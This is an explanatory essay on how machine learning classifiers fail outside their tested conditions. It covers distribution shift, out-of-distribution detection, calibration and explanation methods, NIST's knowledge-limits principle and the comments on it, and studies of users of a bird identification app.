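# How Learned Systems Leave Their Domain of Competence, and When an Explanation Helps

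## What a learned system's competence is, and what counts as an explanation

A machine learning system is a program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a person. To build a spam filter, for instance, engineers collect emails already labelled as spam or not spam, and an algorithm adjusts the program until its output mostly matches the labels. Such systems now read medical scans, steer cars and answer questions, often well. When given a case their developers didn't prepare them for, they usually still produce answers in the same format, so the user sees no sign that anything has changed.

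The domain of competence of a system is the set of conditions under which tests have shown its answers to be reliable enough for a given use. A classifier reliable enough to sort holiday photographs may be far too unreliable to trigger a car's brakes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the boundary of this domain a system's knowledge limits, and says a system should report when it has crossed them. Researchers in explainable AI build tools that show people why a system gave a particular answer. Whether those tools help anyone notice that a system has left its domain depends on how it left, which can happen in several quite different ways.

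### Fitting and testing

X is an input, such as a photograph, and Y is its correct answer. The distribution P(X, Y) describes how often each input occurs with each answer, and the training distribution is the P(X, Y) that supplied the training data. To fit a model f, developers choose a loss l, a number that measures how bad a prediction is. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal settings to make the average loss over the n training examples, (1/n) Σ l(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), as small as it can. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) distinguishes this average from the quantity developers care about, the expected loss over all the data P(X, Y) could produce. Developers can't compute the expected loss because they never have the whole population, so they minimise the average and hope it is a good approximation.

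Average loss on the training examples can be a poor measure of competence, because a program that merely memorised them would have a loss of zero and do no better than guessing on anything new. Developers therefore hold some examples back and test on those. If a model gets 95% of 10,000 held-back images right, the sampling error is only about 0.2 of a percentage point, but the estimate is reliable only for the population that supplied both the training and the test images. Testing ten million more images from the same source would make the estimate more precise without showing how the model performs on images from other sources. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) likewise point out in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* that held-back data are statistically identical to the training data, while real use inevitably brings cases that are not.

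*Dive into Deep Learning* gives an example from its authors' experience, in which a start-up wasted a significant sum of money trying to develop a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. The start-up had blood from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption. Any of these would have been a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data without being what the task is about. A held-back test set drawn from the same patients and students would have confirmed the near-perfect score.

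### Three kinds of shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the data a system meets in use. The joint probability splits into factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

P(Y|X) is the probability of an answer given the input, and P(X|Y) is the probability of an input given the answer. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that track students' learning, classifies shifts in the standard way, naming each after the factor that changes.

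In a covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same ("covariate" is the statistical term for an input feature). Suppose developers train a classifier on photographs of cats and dogs, and users then give it cartoons. The pictures are different, but a drawn cat is still a cat, so the rule linking picture to name still holds.

In a label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. Disease is the usual example, since a disease produces much the same symptoms however common it is. Suppose 80% of people with flu have a fever and a cough, as do 10% of people without flu. In summer, when 2% of the population has flu, a person with those symptoms has a 14% chance of having it. In a winter when 20% has flu, the chance is 67%, but a model fitted in summer would still give 14%. The probability of flu given the symptoms, P(Y|X), has also changed, but only because flu is more common, so correcting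 the model for the new frequency fixes the error.

In a concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, though the inputs may look the same as before. The same fizzy drink is called "soda" in one part of the United States and "pop" or "coke" in another, so a program that learned to name drinks in one region will get names wrong in the next, even if the drinks are all the same.

Each kind of shift is detected differently. An engineer can sometimes detect a covariate shift from the inputs alone, by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If that classifier does no better than chance, the engineer has found no visible change. For a label shift, the engineer can estimate the new label frequencies from how often the model now gives each answer and how often it is known to confuse one answer with another, provided the model was reasonably accurate to begin with and no new categories have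 appeared. A pure concept shift doesn't change the inputs, so detecting it requires new correct answers. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the extreme example of all cats becoming "dogs" overnight and all dogs "cats", which would not change how the pictures look.

Doing well under one kind of shift is also weak evidence that a system will do well under another. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) ran three algorithms that learn by trial and reward in a small grid world, changing one of its components at a time. The ranking of the algorithms depended on which component changed, and none was best in every case.

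### Strange inputs, rare inputs and wrong answers

A shift is a property of a stream of cases, so a single case cannot show it. An out-of-distribution input is a single input that comes from a different source than the training data. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann et al., 2026) treats the search for such inputs as a statistical test on a sample of one. The test assumes that the input came from the training distribution, computes a score, and rejects the assumption if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. A stream can shift without containing any out-of-distribution inputs, and such an input can appear without a shift. If a clinic's patients grow older on average, its stream has shifted even though each patient is of a familiar kind. A kangaroo on a suburban road, an example from *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang et al.,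 2025), is out of distribution for a driving system trained on cars and pedestrians, even if the rest of the day's traffic is just like the training data.

Researchers use the term "out-of-distribution" for four different kinds of data, which Farquhar and Gal separate in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*. They warn that progress on one kind can be mistaken for progress on all of them. Detectors don't reliably distinguish between kinds of unfamiliar data either. Jaziri and colleagues took a standard set of small photographs as the familiar data and tested several detectors on mirrored photographs, deliberately manipulated ones, butterflies and handwritten digits. The detectors generally separated the foreign images from the familiar ones well, but their scores for the different foreign sets overlapped so heavily that they were a poor guide to which set an image came from. The researchers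 also proved that any test built on a single score has this limit, since quite different distributions can produce the same scores. Telling the kinds apart matters in practice because a corrupted image may need cleaning, while a new kind of object may call for retraining.

An unusual input can still belong to the training distribution. A useful test is whether the developers would eventually have collected it if they had continued with the same procedure. If they were collecting pictures of dogs in general, a rare breed passes this test and a fox fails. Li, Kang and colleagues count a car with a large bullbar as out-of-distribution, but by this test the answer depends on where the training footage was recorded, since more filming on country roads in Australia would eventually have captured one.

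Detectors have trouble telling rare but legitimate inputs from foreign ones. *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2025) used training sets in which the most common class had a hundred times as many images as the rarest. In the internal representation of a conventionally trained network, rare classes such as horses and trucks overlapped heavily with foreign images. *VMF-GOS* (2026), another study of imbalanced data, reports that detectors both reject rare legitimate inputs and mistake foreign ones for members of a common class.

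Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not mark out the domain of competence, because a classifier can be right about many unfamiliar inputs and wrong about some familiar ones. Rainey and colleagues trained classifiers on simulated radar images of ten kinds of target, with heavy artificial noise added, then tested them on simulated images without the noise and on real radar images. For the four classifiers they examined closely, the outlier detector flagged 48% to 92% of the clean simulated images but only 16% to 32% of the real ones. Yet accuracy was high on the clean simulated images and lower on the real ones.

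Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that safety monitors should be judged by how many wrong predictions they stop, whatever the origin of the input. Following them, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) defines a model's scope as the inputs on which it is acceptably accurate, however far they lie from the training data. The domain of competence is stricter in one respect, because it includes only conditions under which somebody has checked the system's accuracy. A system may give correct answers in a country where nobody has tested it, but its users don't yet have grounds for relying on them.

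### Two sources of doubt

A prediction can be uncertain because the model has learned too little or because the case is unclear. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that more training data would remove. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of lecture notes, gives the example of a model trained on one hundred dogs and a single cat. The model handles dogs but fails on many cats, and retraining it with more cats fixes the problem. Aleatoric uncertainty is the part that remains even with more examples of the same sort. For instance, repeated measurements of a table with a ruler vary because the markings never line up exactly with the edge, and the hundredth measurement is as noisy as the first.

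A common form of this second trouble is an information limit, where the input is of a kind the system handles but does not contain enough information to determine the answer. A photograph of a pet in a dark room may not show whether the animal is a cat or a dog, however many pets were in the training set. The remedy is to take another photograph with the light on. More generally, *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring something additional about the case can reduce uncertainty that more training cases would not.

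The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends partly on how one frames the problem. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which is pure chance to a bystander but much less so to someone who knows the coin's full physical state. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers use the two terms to mean too many different things. They propose starting from a decision and the consequences of getting it wrong, then asking how much of the present uncertainty would disappear after unlimited new data. Nobody can observe that end state, so methods have to estimate it from the current model, and the estimates can be far off. The paper also calls it misleading to suppose that measured epistemic uncertainty simply rises as inputs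 move away from the training data. The distinction is still worth keeping because an operator can use it to decide whether to gather more examples or more information about the current one.

### Why confidence is not familiarity

Most classifiers attach a probability to each answer, but a high probability does not show that the input resembles the training data. Suppose a program tells cats from dogs by body weight alone, and no animal in its training set weighed more than 30 kg. It computes a score z = (weight in kg − 10) / 5 and converts it into a confidence in "dog" with the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). For a 20 kg dog, z is 2 and the confidence is 88%. For a 60 kg sheep, z is 10 and the program reports "dog" with over 99.99% confidence, in a weight range where it had no training data. For a 10 kg terrier, the confidence is 50%, even if the training set contains dozens of them. The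 confidence depends on how far the weight is from the 10 kg dividing line, and the formula has no term for how close it is to the training examples.

Large networks can have the same problem. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for a common type of network, whose units pass on positive signals and output zero for negative ones. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and inside each region its scores are a linear function of the input, as in the toy model. An input moved far enough in almost any direction enters a last region that extends to infinity. As it moves farther, one class's score grows steadily larger relative to the others, and the reported probability of that class approaches 100%. The proof needs only a mild condition on the network. Rescaling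 the probabilities afterwards does not help, and neither does an option to refuse low-confidence cases, because the network reports high confidence in these cases.

The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded and an image therefore cannot move arbitrarily far from the data. The behaviour also depends on the network's design. Hein and colleagues show that an older design, in which each unit responds only near a stored example, falls back to equal probabilities for all classes far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the ordinary network, which the network predicts for inputs far from the data. Confidence can still be misleading on ordinary images. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on pictures of clothing.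 The network was uncertain about most of the clothing, but it classified some of it as confidently as any digit, and it was uncertain about some badly written digits.

### Four kinds of explanation

Explanations of a model's answer also come in different kinds. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes three research communities that work largely separately. One traces a model's behaviour to its input, another to its training data, and the third to its internal parts. Counterfactuals are a fourth kind of explanation. The sheep that the toy program mistook for a dog can illustrate all four.

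- An attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output, for an image often as a coloured map over the pixels. For the sheep, all the credit goes to weight, which is true and gives no hint of a problem.
- A counterfactual is the smallest change to the input that would alter the answer. Had the animal weighed less than 10 kg, the program would have said "cat". That is true as well, and just as unhelpful.
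- Similar training examples are the past cases that most resemble this one. The closest are dogs of 30 kg, half the weight of the animal on the scales, and an attentive user might start to wonder.
- An account of the internal mechanism describes the steps by which the model computed its answer. Here it is one line of arithmetic, and anyone who reads it can see that it has no way of answering "neither".

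The mechanism is much harder to find in a real network, but knowing it can help identify the network's limits. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes identifying the internal features that the final stage of an aircraft's vision network relies on. If an image fails to activate them, the system should discard the prediction, even when the image looks normal and the output has a high confidence score.

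### Three questions for every case

Explaining a system's answer may or may not reveal that the system has left its domain of competence. The sheep example suggests that this depends on the kind of explanation and on what the user already knows. An attribution that highlights the wrong part of a picture may immediately expose a shortcut, but after a concept shift, the same method would show the model weighting the evidence exactly as before.

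A bare warning is sometimes enough. Valdenegro-Toro remarks that a confidence score is already a simple explanation, and a user whose photograph was taken in the dark needs only the message "too poor to judge, take another." A warning is less useful when the right response depends on the cause of the problem.

An explanation's accuracy, which researchers also call fidelity or faithfulness, is how correctly it describes the process that produced the output. This doesn't depend on whether the output was right. The counterfactual for the sheep, for example, accurately explained a wrong answer. But most explanations of large models come from separate, approximate methods that make their own errors, and an input outside the model's domain may also be outside the explanation method's domain.

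## The bird classifier in the NIST principles: an apple, a blurred bird and an unknown species

In 2020 NIST researchers set out to define what makes an AI system explainable, as a first step towards measuring explanations, and they settled on four principles. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the final version:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its process.
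- Meaningful: the people who receive the explanation can understand it.
- Explanation Accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output.
- Knowledge Limits: the system operates only under the conditions its developers designed it for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

Three of these describe explanations, while Knowledge Limits is about whether the system should answer at all. Phillips and colleagues include it because the other three assume that the system is working within its limits. An accurate explanation can accompany a wrong answer, as it did when the toy program called a sheep a dog. The Future of Life Institute argues in *FLI Comments to NIST on Explainable AI Principles* (2021) that explainability helps safety especially when a system follows the Knowledge Limits principle, because developers and users can then spot an algorithm's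 limitations before they cause serious harm.

### From faces to birds

The principle first appeared in February 2020, in a paper on face recognition titled *Four Principles of Explainable AI as Applied to Biometrics* (Phillips and Przybocki, 2020). The paper described a system built to compare faces seen from the front. Given two photographs from other angles, the system can still compute how similar the faces are, and the number looks like any other. Phillips and Przybocki wanted the system to decline such a comparison and alert its operators. They wrote that a system "only produces decisions under the conditions it was designed and tested".

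That wording has no condition about confidence, though one of the paper's case studies came close to including one. A speaker recognition system, such as a bank might use to check a caller's identity, compares two speech samples and declares a match if a score is above a threshold. Phillips and Przybocki suggested adding ranges in which the system makes no decision, to cover recordings that are poor or too few, and callers who yell, cry or laugh instead of talking.

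NIST released a general draft in August 2020, with a bird classifier as its example, and invited comments until 15 October. The draft changed the principle in two ways. It allowed a system to operate under the conditions its developers had designed it for "or when the system reaches a sufficient confidence in its output". It also dropped the requirement of testing from the definition, and the final report did not restore it. That was a loss, because a developer's intentions are not evidence of a system's competence. The start-up designed its blood test for older men but could not tell from its data whether the test worked on them.

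### The apple and the blurred bird

The final report describes two ways a system can exceed its limits. The query may lie outside the system's domain, as when a user gives the bird classifier a picture of an apple. Or the confidence of the most likely answer may fall below a threshold, as with a blurred photograph of a bird. For the blurred bird, Phillips and colleagues suggest that the system could reply that it has found a bird but the image quality is too low to identify it.

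For the apple, the system could reply that it found no bird in the image and therefore cannot give an answer. Phillips and colleagues call this reply "both an answer and an explanation". It responds to the query and gives the reason no species is named. Their claim relies on a very broad definition of an explanation, which covers any evidence or reasoning related to an output or a process. Even a siren can qualify, if its pitch indicates something about a system's status. By this definition, a warning that includes a reason is an explanation. The user needs nothing more for the apple, and a heatmap showing which parts of it looked most like a cardinal would not help.

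Whether the reply is an accurate explanation depends on how the system works. Suppose a developer builds a classifier that can only choose among 500 species, and programs it to print "no bird found" whenever its highest probability is under 50%. Given an apple, it may print the right words without checking whether the picture contains a bird, and it might print the same words for a badly lit robin. To meet NIST's standard of Explanation Accuracy, the system needs a step that makes this check. The reply to the blurred bird requires a second check, on image quality.

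### What "or" permits and "and" forbids

Stephanie Tsuei (2020), a graduate student at UCLA who also worked on autonomous systems at the aerospace company Northrop Grumman, asked NIST to replace the draft's "or" with "and", especially for safety-critical systems. Suppose the bird classifier needs 90% confidence to count as sufficiently sure. The two wordings then have these consequences:

| Photograph | Within the design conditions? | Confidence | Draft ("or") | Final report ("and") |
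|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp picture of a robin | Yes | 97% | Answer | Answer |
| Blurred bird | Yes | 40% | Answer | Decline |
| Apple that the system takes for a cardinal | No | 95% | Answer | Decline |
| Apple that resembles no bird | No | 30% | Decline | Decline |

Taken literally, the draft's definition would have let the system name the blurred bird, because it is a bird, and the first apple, because the classifier's confidence is high. The definition also contradicted a later passage of the draft, under which systems should identify cases they were not designed for or in which their answers are unreliable. A system that declines when either condition fails operates only when both hold. The final report uses "and" instead, which removes the contradiction.

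Tsuei argued that machine learning assumes test cases come from the same distribution as the training data. An algorithm may happen to do well on other data, but she thought such a coincidence should require extra testing. Aircraft makers face the same requirement when they use off-the-shelf parts in ways their designers did not intend.

Tsuei also urged NIST to consider how researchers measure uncertainty, since a system's stated confidence can be badly wrong. A classifier is well calibrated if 90% of the answers to which it assigns 90% confidence are correct. She cited research on a modern image network in which only about 60% of such answers were correct. In another comment on the draft, Datta, Sen and Gopinath also asked NIST to mention calibration. Under the final wording, a misleading confidence score is no longer enough for the system to accept the picture of the apple, provided the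 system has some other way of recognising that the picture is outside its domain.

### A clear picture of a species it never learned

Thomas Boggs of Leidos, a US defence and technology contractor, thought the blurred bird was the wrong example of a knowledge limit. The classifier may have learned the species, but the photograph doesn't contain enough information to identify it. His example of a knowledge limit was a picture of a bird the system had not learned to recognise. The picture is in the domain, since it shows a bird, and it is clear enough for an expert to name the species, but the right name isn't among the system's options. He proposed three categories: out of domain for the apple, information limit for the blurred bird, and knowledge limit for the unknown species.

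The final report kept the two-way division, and the unknown species has no clear place in it. If the developers designed the classifier for photographs of birds, a sharp photograph of a raven meets the design condition even if the training set had crows and no ravens. Only low confidence would then keep the system from answering, and if the classifier reports "crow" at 95%, the system may answer even under the "and" wording. The developers could instead define the design conditions as photographs of the 500 species on their list. The raven would then be out of domain along with the apple, and the system should decline to answer. But it would have to detect that the bird is not one of the 500, which is usually harder than recognizing that an apple is not a bird.

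Boggs's division is more useful in practice because his three categories call for different responses. A user who photographed an apple can point the camera at a bird instead, and one whose bird is blurred can take a steadier picture. The raven photograph is already sharp, so retaking it won't correct the answer. The user needs a field guide or an experienced birdwatcher, and the developers need to add ravens to the training data. A system that checks only its own confidence can't distinguish these cases. It might report that the image quality is too low when the user has an excellent photograph of a rare bird, leading them to retake it needlessly.

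John Hyatt wanted NIST to let a system give a partial answer instead of only naming a species or declining to answer. A system might report a 50% chance of one species, 25% of another and 5% for each of five more, which can be more useful than no answer to someone weighing a risk. For the blurred bird, he suggested a reply that lists the likely species with their probabilities and rules out the rest, provided the probabilities were well calibrated. The final definition of the principle does not include this option. Such a reply suits the blurred bird much better than the raven, for which every species on the list would be wrong.

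### What a system can judge about itself

Robert Hoffman (2020), of the Institute for Human & Machine Cognition in Florida, made the most sweeping objection to the draft. In a short email, he told NIST that each of the four principles "is a myth" and that the draft's literature review was conceptually out of date. He did not argue for these claims in the email, so readers have little to assess.

The Center for Data Innovation (2020), a technology policy think tank, complained more specifically that NIST was confusing the developers who create a system with the operators who use it. A developer who publishes a general classification algorithm can't foresee every harm it might do, and harms in consumer finance are quite different from harms in healthcare. The think tank argued that only an operator can verify that a system is working under the conditions it was designed for or decide when its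 confidence is sufficient.

This is right about the threshold. How much confidence is enough depends on what happens if the answer is wrong, and a classifier has no information about that unless somebody supplies it. An operator who sees all the cases is also better placed to notice a gradual shift. But a system can check whether a photograph contains a bird without knowing what harm a wrong answer would cause. NIST's draft asked systems to identify cases they were not designed for or could not answer reliably enough, which is a much smaller demand than predicting every harmful outcome.

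People also struggle to judge their own limits. Phillips and colleagues reviewed the psychological research and found that people, including experts, are generally poor at estimating how well they perform compared with others. They do better when asked how sure they are of a single decision, where their confidence predicts their accuracy better than chance.

NIST said little about how to measure whether a machine meets the knowledge limits principle. Its final report has sections on evaluating whether explanations are meaningful and accurate, but NIST omitted one on knowledge limits, saying that little work existed. That understates what was available, since Tsuei's comment had listed papers on calibration and on detecting out-of-distribution inputs, which address the same problem under other names.

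NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations from January 2023, gives more of the responsibility to people. Under MAP 2.2, organisations should document a system's knowledge limits and how people will use and oversee its output, in enough detail to help those who must act on it. Under MEASURE 2.6, they should show that the system can fail safely if it operates beyond those limits. This partly matches the Center for Data Innovation's position, but documentation can't replace a warning at the moment of use. A birdwatcher who doesn't recognise a bird can't check whether it is among the 500 species that the manual says the classifier has learned.

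### What users of a real bird app wanted to know

NIST's classifier is imaginary, but Merlin is a real one. The Cornell Lab of Ornithology makes this free phone app, which names birds from photographs and sound recordings and has over a million downloads. Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Help Me Help the AI*, interviewed 20 active users for about an hour each, choosing them to include novices and experts in both birds and AI. The researchers had no access to Merlin's models, so they made mock-ups of explanations and showed them alongside three real identifications, two of which were wrong. The mock-ups were of four kinds:

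- a heatmap of the important regions of the photograph
- similar photographs from the training data
- a scored list of concepts, such as "long beak"
- boxes matching parts of the bird to parts of training photographs.

The study therefore records what users wanted and expected from explanations. It did not measure whether real ones would improve their decisions.

In a survey about the system, participants were curious about almost everything, but many said they wouldn't go to much trouble to find out. All 20 wanted practical information that would help them use the app. Eight wanted it to display its confidence, and six wanted to know generally what it could and couldn't do. Four had already tried something like the apple test by playing sounds to the app that didn't come from birds, such as other animals or human impressions of birds. One participant suggested that if the app couldn't identify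 the exact species, it could label the bird as a member of the wren family. This is close to what Hyatt had proposed to NIST.

Some participants also wanted explanations to help them take better pictures. One was already brightening dark photographs and choosing side views because Merlin did better with bright side views. Another complained that heatmaps and similar training photographs wouldn't tell users whether to take a different photo.

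Fourteen participants named the matching boxes as a favourite, partly because birdwatchers also identify birds by their parts. Many found the heatmap too coarse, and a common remark was "It's just highlighting the bird." A heatmap could highlight the bird just as well when the system calls a raven a crow. The boxes are more likely to expose such an error because users can see whether the matched beaks look alike, and one participant said poor matches would make them more sceptical. Two others worried that a convincing explanation of a wrong identification could make users believe it more firmly, which would be especially bad for people trying to learn.

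A companion paper, *Humans, AI, and Context* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2023), used the same interviews to study when people relied on the app. Most participants thought the app was right nine or ten times out of ten, but they didn't accept every answer. They were more doubtful if the named species was rare in the area, or if the bird was one of the many small brown ones that even experts confuse. Some compared their photograph or recording with the app's reference examples, looked for a bird they had only heard, or asked other birdwatchers. Four disregarded answers they couldn't verify.

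The researchers also asked whether participants would recommend Merlin to a vet who needed to know the species of a sick bird before treating it. Some would, as long as somebody checked the result. Others doubted it would work, and one participant with a background in AI assumed the app had not been trained on sick birds and said, "I can totally see it doing something crazy." The sick bird doesn't fit neatly into Boggs's three categories. It is a bird, the photograph may be sharp, and the app may normally identify its species well, but illness or youth has changed its appearance. A list of the species the app can identify would not warn the vet that it might misidentify this bird.

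Three participants who knew little about birds said they couldn't judge how accurate the app was. One said it had seemed perfect so far, but "I don't know enough to know if it would be making mistakes." Two of the three worked with or studied AI, but their technical knowledge didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones, because the checks other users relied on mostly required knowing something about birds.

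## Image classifiers shown a class they were never trained on

A classifier that has learned crows but not ravens has no correct label for a raven, however sharp the photograph. Developers often deal with new classes by adding an out-of-distribution detector. Many detectors can be added after training because they reuse numbers the classifier already computes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that these numbers don't measure whether an image belongs to the training distribution, and that better formulas won't fix this.

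### How a detector works

A detector computes a score s(x) for an image x, with higher scores for images that seem more familiar, and raises the alarm if the score is below a threshold. The two main families of score use different parts of the classifier. Most of the network's layers turn the image into a list of numbers called features, e(x). The last layer turns the features into one number zₖ for each class k, and the softmax function converts these into probabilities:

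p(k|x) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the classifier's confidence in its top answer:

s(x) = maxₖ p(k|x)

Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability a classifier assigns to its top class, in 2016 as a baseline for detecting both misclassified and out-of-distribution examples. Many more elaborate scores followed, and researchers still compare new ones with this baseline.

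Methods in the other family measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images. For the Mahalanobis distance, the developer computes the average features μ_c of each class c, and a matrix Σ that records how the features vary around those averages. The score is

s(x) = −min_c (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

so an image scores low if it is far from even the nearest class. The term Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the training images themselves vary widely. Suppose two features vary independently, one with a variance of 4 and the other with a variance of 0.25. An image that is 2 units from the average on the first feature adds 2²/4 = 1 to the distance, while the same gap on the second adds 2²/0.25 = 16.

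To test a detector, researchers run it on familiar and foreign images and calculate the AUROC, the chance that a random familiar image scores higher than a random foreign one. Suppose three familiar images score 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60, and two foreign images score 0.95 and 0.50. The familiar image scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC covers every threshold, but a working system must use one. Researchers often report the share of foreign images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images.

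### When a new class has the features of an old one

Li and colleagues trained a small network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. When they then showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis distance separated these from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network had only needed to tell cats from vehicles, and the features that distinguish cats from trucks mostly distinguish dogs from trucks too. Training did not reward learning how cats differ from dogs, so the features of the dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats.

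This criticism is easier to make of a network trained on only three classes, so Li and colleagues also tested four networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand classes. For each network and each set of foreign images, they trained an "oracle", a simple linear classifier, to separate the two groups using labelled examples of both and the network's features from just before the last layer. A real detector doesn't get labelled foreign examples in advance, so the oracle approximates the best result that any detector could reach with those features. On the harder foreign sets, even the oracle couldn't clearly separate the groups. The researchers call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong, because the oracle was linear and used features from only one layer. A detector that also uses features from earlier layers might find differences that the network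 later discards.

In a second experiment, on features that did differ, Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to familiar and foreign images together. They kept the number of directions, between 32 and 256, that gave the Mahalanobis distance its best AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, a newer type of image network, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But choosing the directions required the foreign images. The 32 directions that helped one network detect the new classes in a set called ImageNet-OOD made it significantly worse at detecting textures and wildlife photographs.

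Some of the gain doesn't require foreign images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, chose the directions from the training images alone. On convolutional networks, the older type, this improved the Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons, but not enough to place it among the leading detectors. Developers can therefore remove some noise in advance, but must know what a new class is to tailor a detector to it.

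### Doubt about the label and doubt about belonging

Another weakness of the maximum softmax probability is that it measures how strongly the classifier favors one known class over the others, not whether the image belongs to any of them. It can therefore be low for an ambiguous image of a known class and high for an image of an unknown one.

A network can be uncertain about a familiar image because more than one label fits. A photograph of a desk can show a keyboard and a mouse, both of which are ImageNet classes, and the network may divide its probability between them. Li and colleagues found that networks were much more uncertain about ImageNet photographs with several valid labels than about other familiar images. Scores based on uncertainty separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

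A classifier may also label a foreign image with high confidence. In one test, a small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. ImageNet networks gave striped textures confidence scores so similar to those of familiar images that telling them apart by score was close to guessing. Across 14 networks and three foreign sets, a threshold on the maximum softmax probability that accepted 95% of familiar images also let through an average of 66.5% of the foreign ones.

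### Larger models, ensembles and known outliers

Larger networks trained on more varied data do better because they learn more features, some of which happen to distinguish the new classes. The share of ImageNet-OOD images that passed the same 95% threshold fell from 77% for a standard network, ResNet-50, to 56% for the largest model that Li and colleagues tested, which was trained on internet-scale data. But even the oracle's AUROC for that model was below 0.95, and the best practical detector's was lower still. A few networks improved sharply because their earlier training had included the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images, so the classes weren't new to them.

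A more accurate classifier isn't always better for detecting unfamiliar classes. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in training method. Average detection improved with accuracy up to about 76%, which the original training method reaches, and then declined slightly. Some of the methods that raise accuracy further also compress the features, which makes those of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

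An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks, and disagreement among them is a common measure of epistemic uncertainty. Li and colleagues object that with unlimited familiar data the networks would all agree, even though foreign images would still exist. They illustrated this with a network whose last layer keeps a range of plausible settings instead of one. As they added training data, the range narrowed and detection got worse, approaching that of an ordinary network. This shows that disagreement is different from foreignness, but ensembles may still be useful with the amounts of data developers have, and the experiment did not test an ensemble of whole networks.

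Developers can also train on known outliers, a method called outlier exposure. They add a second term to the training loss:

L = average of ℓ(f(x), y) over familiar images + α · average of ℓ(f(x′), u) over outliers

Here u gives every known class the same probability, so the second term penalises confident answers on outliers, and α sets the weight of that penalty. Li and colleagues trained a network on ten classes of small photographs, with other photographs as the outliers. Detection improved on most sets of new classes but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. Training with outliers also made the network more than 10% less accurate on pictures of its ten known classes that came from other sources or had been artificially corrupted.

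Adding a "none of these" class has a similar limit. In one experiment, a network was trained to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these". It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

A generative model estimates how probable an image is under the training distribution, p(x), but a low probability doesn't make an image foreign. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the pictures show dogs and half show cats, spread evenly over the breeds, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that captured this distribution perfectly would give an ordinary dog a much lower probability than any cat, so the dog would look more foreign. The right measure is the ratio p(x|foreign) / p(x), but nobody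 can calculate the numerator without knowing what foreign images will look like.

### What the detectors do well

Many detectors still get good results. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, report that the maximum softmax probability averaged an AUROC of 0.91 for a classifier of ten everyday classes, tested against foreign sets that look quite unlike the familiar images, such as house numbers and textures. Several newer scores reached 0.93. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability fell from 0.90 for wildlife photographs to 0.80 for a set chosen to be difficult. Krumpl and colleagues found that the type of foreign data accounted for about a third of the variation in their results, more than any other factor.

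Guérin and colleagues offer a more basic defence, that a system may only need to warn about inputs it will get wrong. Two networks would then need different monitors, even if they learned from the same images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* points out that many existing detectors can serve as such monitors.

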